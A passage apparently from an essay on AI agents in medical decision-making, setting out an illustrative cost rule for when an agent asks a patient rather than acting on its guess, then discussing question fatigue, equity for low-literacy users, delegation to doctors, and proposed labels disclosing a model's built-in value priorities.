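An agent that followed all six steps for every small choice would soon annoy its user. A simple rule can help it decide when to ask. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose that the agent's guess about what a user would want if fully informed is wrong 20% of the time, and the user's own answer is wrong 10% of the time. Acting on either one when it is wrong causes 30 units of harm. Relying on the guess causes an average of 0.20 × 30 = 6 units of harm, and relying on the answer causes 0.10 × 30 = 3. Asking prevents 3 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if the time and effort of answering are a burden of less than 3 units to the user.

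If g is the error rate of the guess, a is the error rate of the answer, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when:

(g − a) × L > c

| Situation | Guess wrong | Answer wrong | Cost of an error | Saved by asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 20% | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| A more certain guess | 12% | 10% | 30 | 0.6 |
| A minor choice, such as an appointment time | 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
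| An irreversible operation | 20% | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| A user who has not yet heard the facts | 20% | 25% | 30 | −1.5 |

In the last row, asking does harm because an uninformed patient's answer is less reliable than the agent's guess. The agent should explain the options rather than act on its guess.

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are well calibrated. An agent that is wrong 20% of the time but estimates its error rate at 5% would never ask. Developers could estimate the error rates of the agent's guesses and of users' first answers with a test like the one Mulley and colleagues propose, by comparing both with what the same users say once they are well informed.

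The agent can also compare the user's answer with its own guess to see when to be careful. If there are two options and the errors are independent, the guess and the answer agree 74% of the time, and when they agree, both are wrong in fewer than 3% of cases. They disagree 26% of the time, and the user's answer is then wrong in 31% of cases (0.08 / 0.26). If the agent asks again in those cases and follows the new answer, the error rate falls from 31% to 10%, which saves about 6 units. The second question is therefore worth twice as much as the first if the agent asks it only after a disagreement. The agent should word it differently, because a user who misunderstood the question once may well misunderstand it again.

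The rule is based on average harm and does not address consent. The agent should therefore always ask before committing a user to treatment, however accurate its guesses are, and use the rule for everything else.

### Tired users, unclear explanations and delegation

Each question can make the next one more tiresome. Suppose the first places a burden of 1 unit on the user and each later question adds half a unit more than the one before it. The fifth then has a burden of 3 units. If each question has a benefit of 3 units, the fifth brings no net gain, so only four are worth asking in one sitting. The agent should begin with the questions that could prevent the most harm and leave the others for another day.

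Decision aids also take up clinics' time. *The Implementation of Shared Decision-Making Using Patient Decision Aid Tools*, a review of breast cancer care, identifies consultation time as a key obstacle. Smith and colleagues report that adding one set of decision aids to the electronic records of five American medical centers took 18 months. An agent could save staff some time by explaining the options before the visit, but Mulley and colleagues note that some patients find it hard to think carefully when they are ill or scared.

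People who struggle with health information may benefit least from these safeguards, even though they may need them most. According to Smith and colleagues, only 11% of the decision aids in a large set of randomized trials had been designed or tested with socially disadvantaged people. Aids that do take these groups into account improve users' knowledge and reduce their decisional conflict.

The rule for when to ask could make this inequality worse. When users misunderstand the options, their answers contain more errors, and the calculated benefit of asking them falls. An agent that applied the rule mechanically would consult these users less often and act on its own guesses more often. Developers should treat a high error rate as a sign that the explanation is poor, and test the agent separately with people who have low health literacy.

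AI might be good at improving those explanations. Smith and colleagues suggest that it can simplify text, translate it cheaply, and let people ask questions without time pressure or shame. But simplification can introduce mistakes, and Krenn and colleagues (2026) consider expert review essential before simplified materials reach the public. Experts can't check every reply an agent writes, but a developer could have them approve a library of explanations and restrict the agent to those when it describes risks.

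Some patients would rather leave the decision to someone else. NICE and IPDAS both include, among their optional criteria, evidence that an aid helps people take part in decisions as much as they wish. An agent should respect a patient's wish to delegate, but it needs to find out who the patient wants to make the decision, because "You choose" might mean the agent, the doctor or a husband sitting nearby.

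Many patients who want to delegate a decision probably mean to delegate it to their doctor. *Attitudes toward large language model-based Artificial Intelligence systems as an information source* (Moser, Buchecker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 400 radiotherapy patients in Munich. Only 28.7% were interested in using a language model, and 65.8% expected to keep trusting physicians more than the models even as the models improved. The survey ended in February 2025, and 82% of the patients had never used such a model, so attitudes may have changed since then. A doctor may still misread a patient's values, so the agent can help by sending the doctor a short summary of them that the patient has confirmed.

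### Labels for a model's own leanings

The procedure deals with the user's values, but the model behind the agent also has default priorities that can affect which options come first. Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues (2026) propose a label called "Values In the Model" that would disclose them. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. An AI system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each procedure recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Both recommendations are medically defensible, and the patient can't tell that money influenced them.

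Developers would supply part of the label by disclosing whether they had designed the system to favor anyone's interests. The rest would come from testing the model on cases in which values conflict. In one such case, a young woman with anorexia refuses food supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Among clinicians, 53% gave priority to preventing harm and 47% to her autonomy, and 14 language models also disagreed. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would judge a large set of cases. The label could then show, for example, that a model's choices usually match those of most insurers but not those of most patients.

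*The Value Sensitivity Gap* argues that each specialty needs its own label, because GPT-5.2 rated its default advice as more aggressive for the heart patient than for the cancer patient. There was only one patient per specialty, so the difference may come from the individual cases rather than the specialties. A reliable label would need many cases in each specialty, and new ones regularly, because developers may train later models on the published cases.

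No published trial seems to have tested whether such labels help patients choose. A label also describes a model's general tendencies, so it can't show whether the agent has understood a particular user. Disclosing payments is simpler and closer to the existing standards. If a clinic pays an agent's developer for each booking, the agent should say so next to that clinic's name, before the user chooses.
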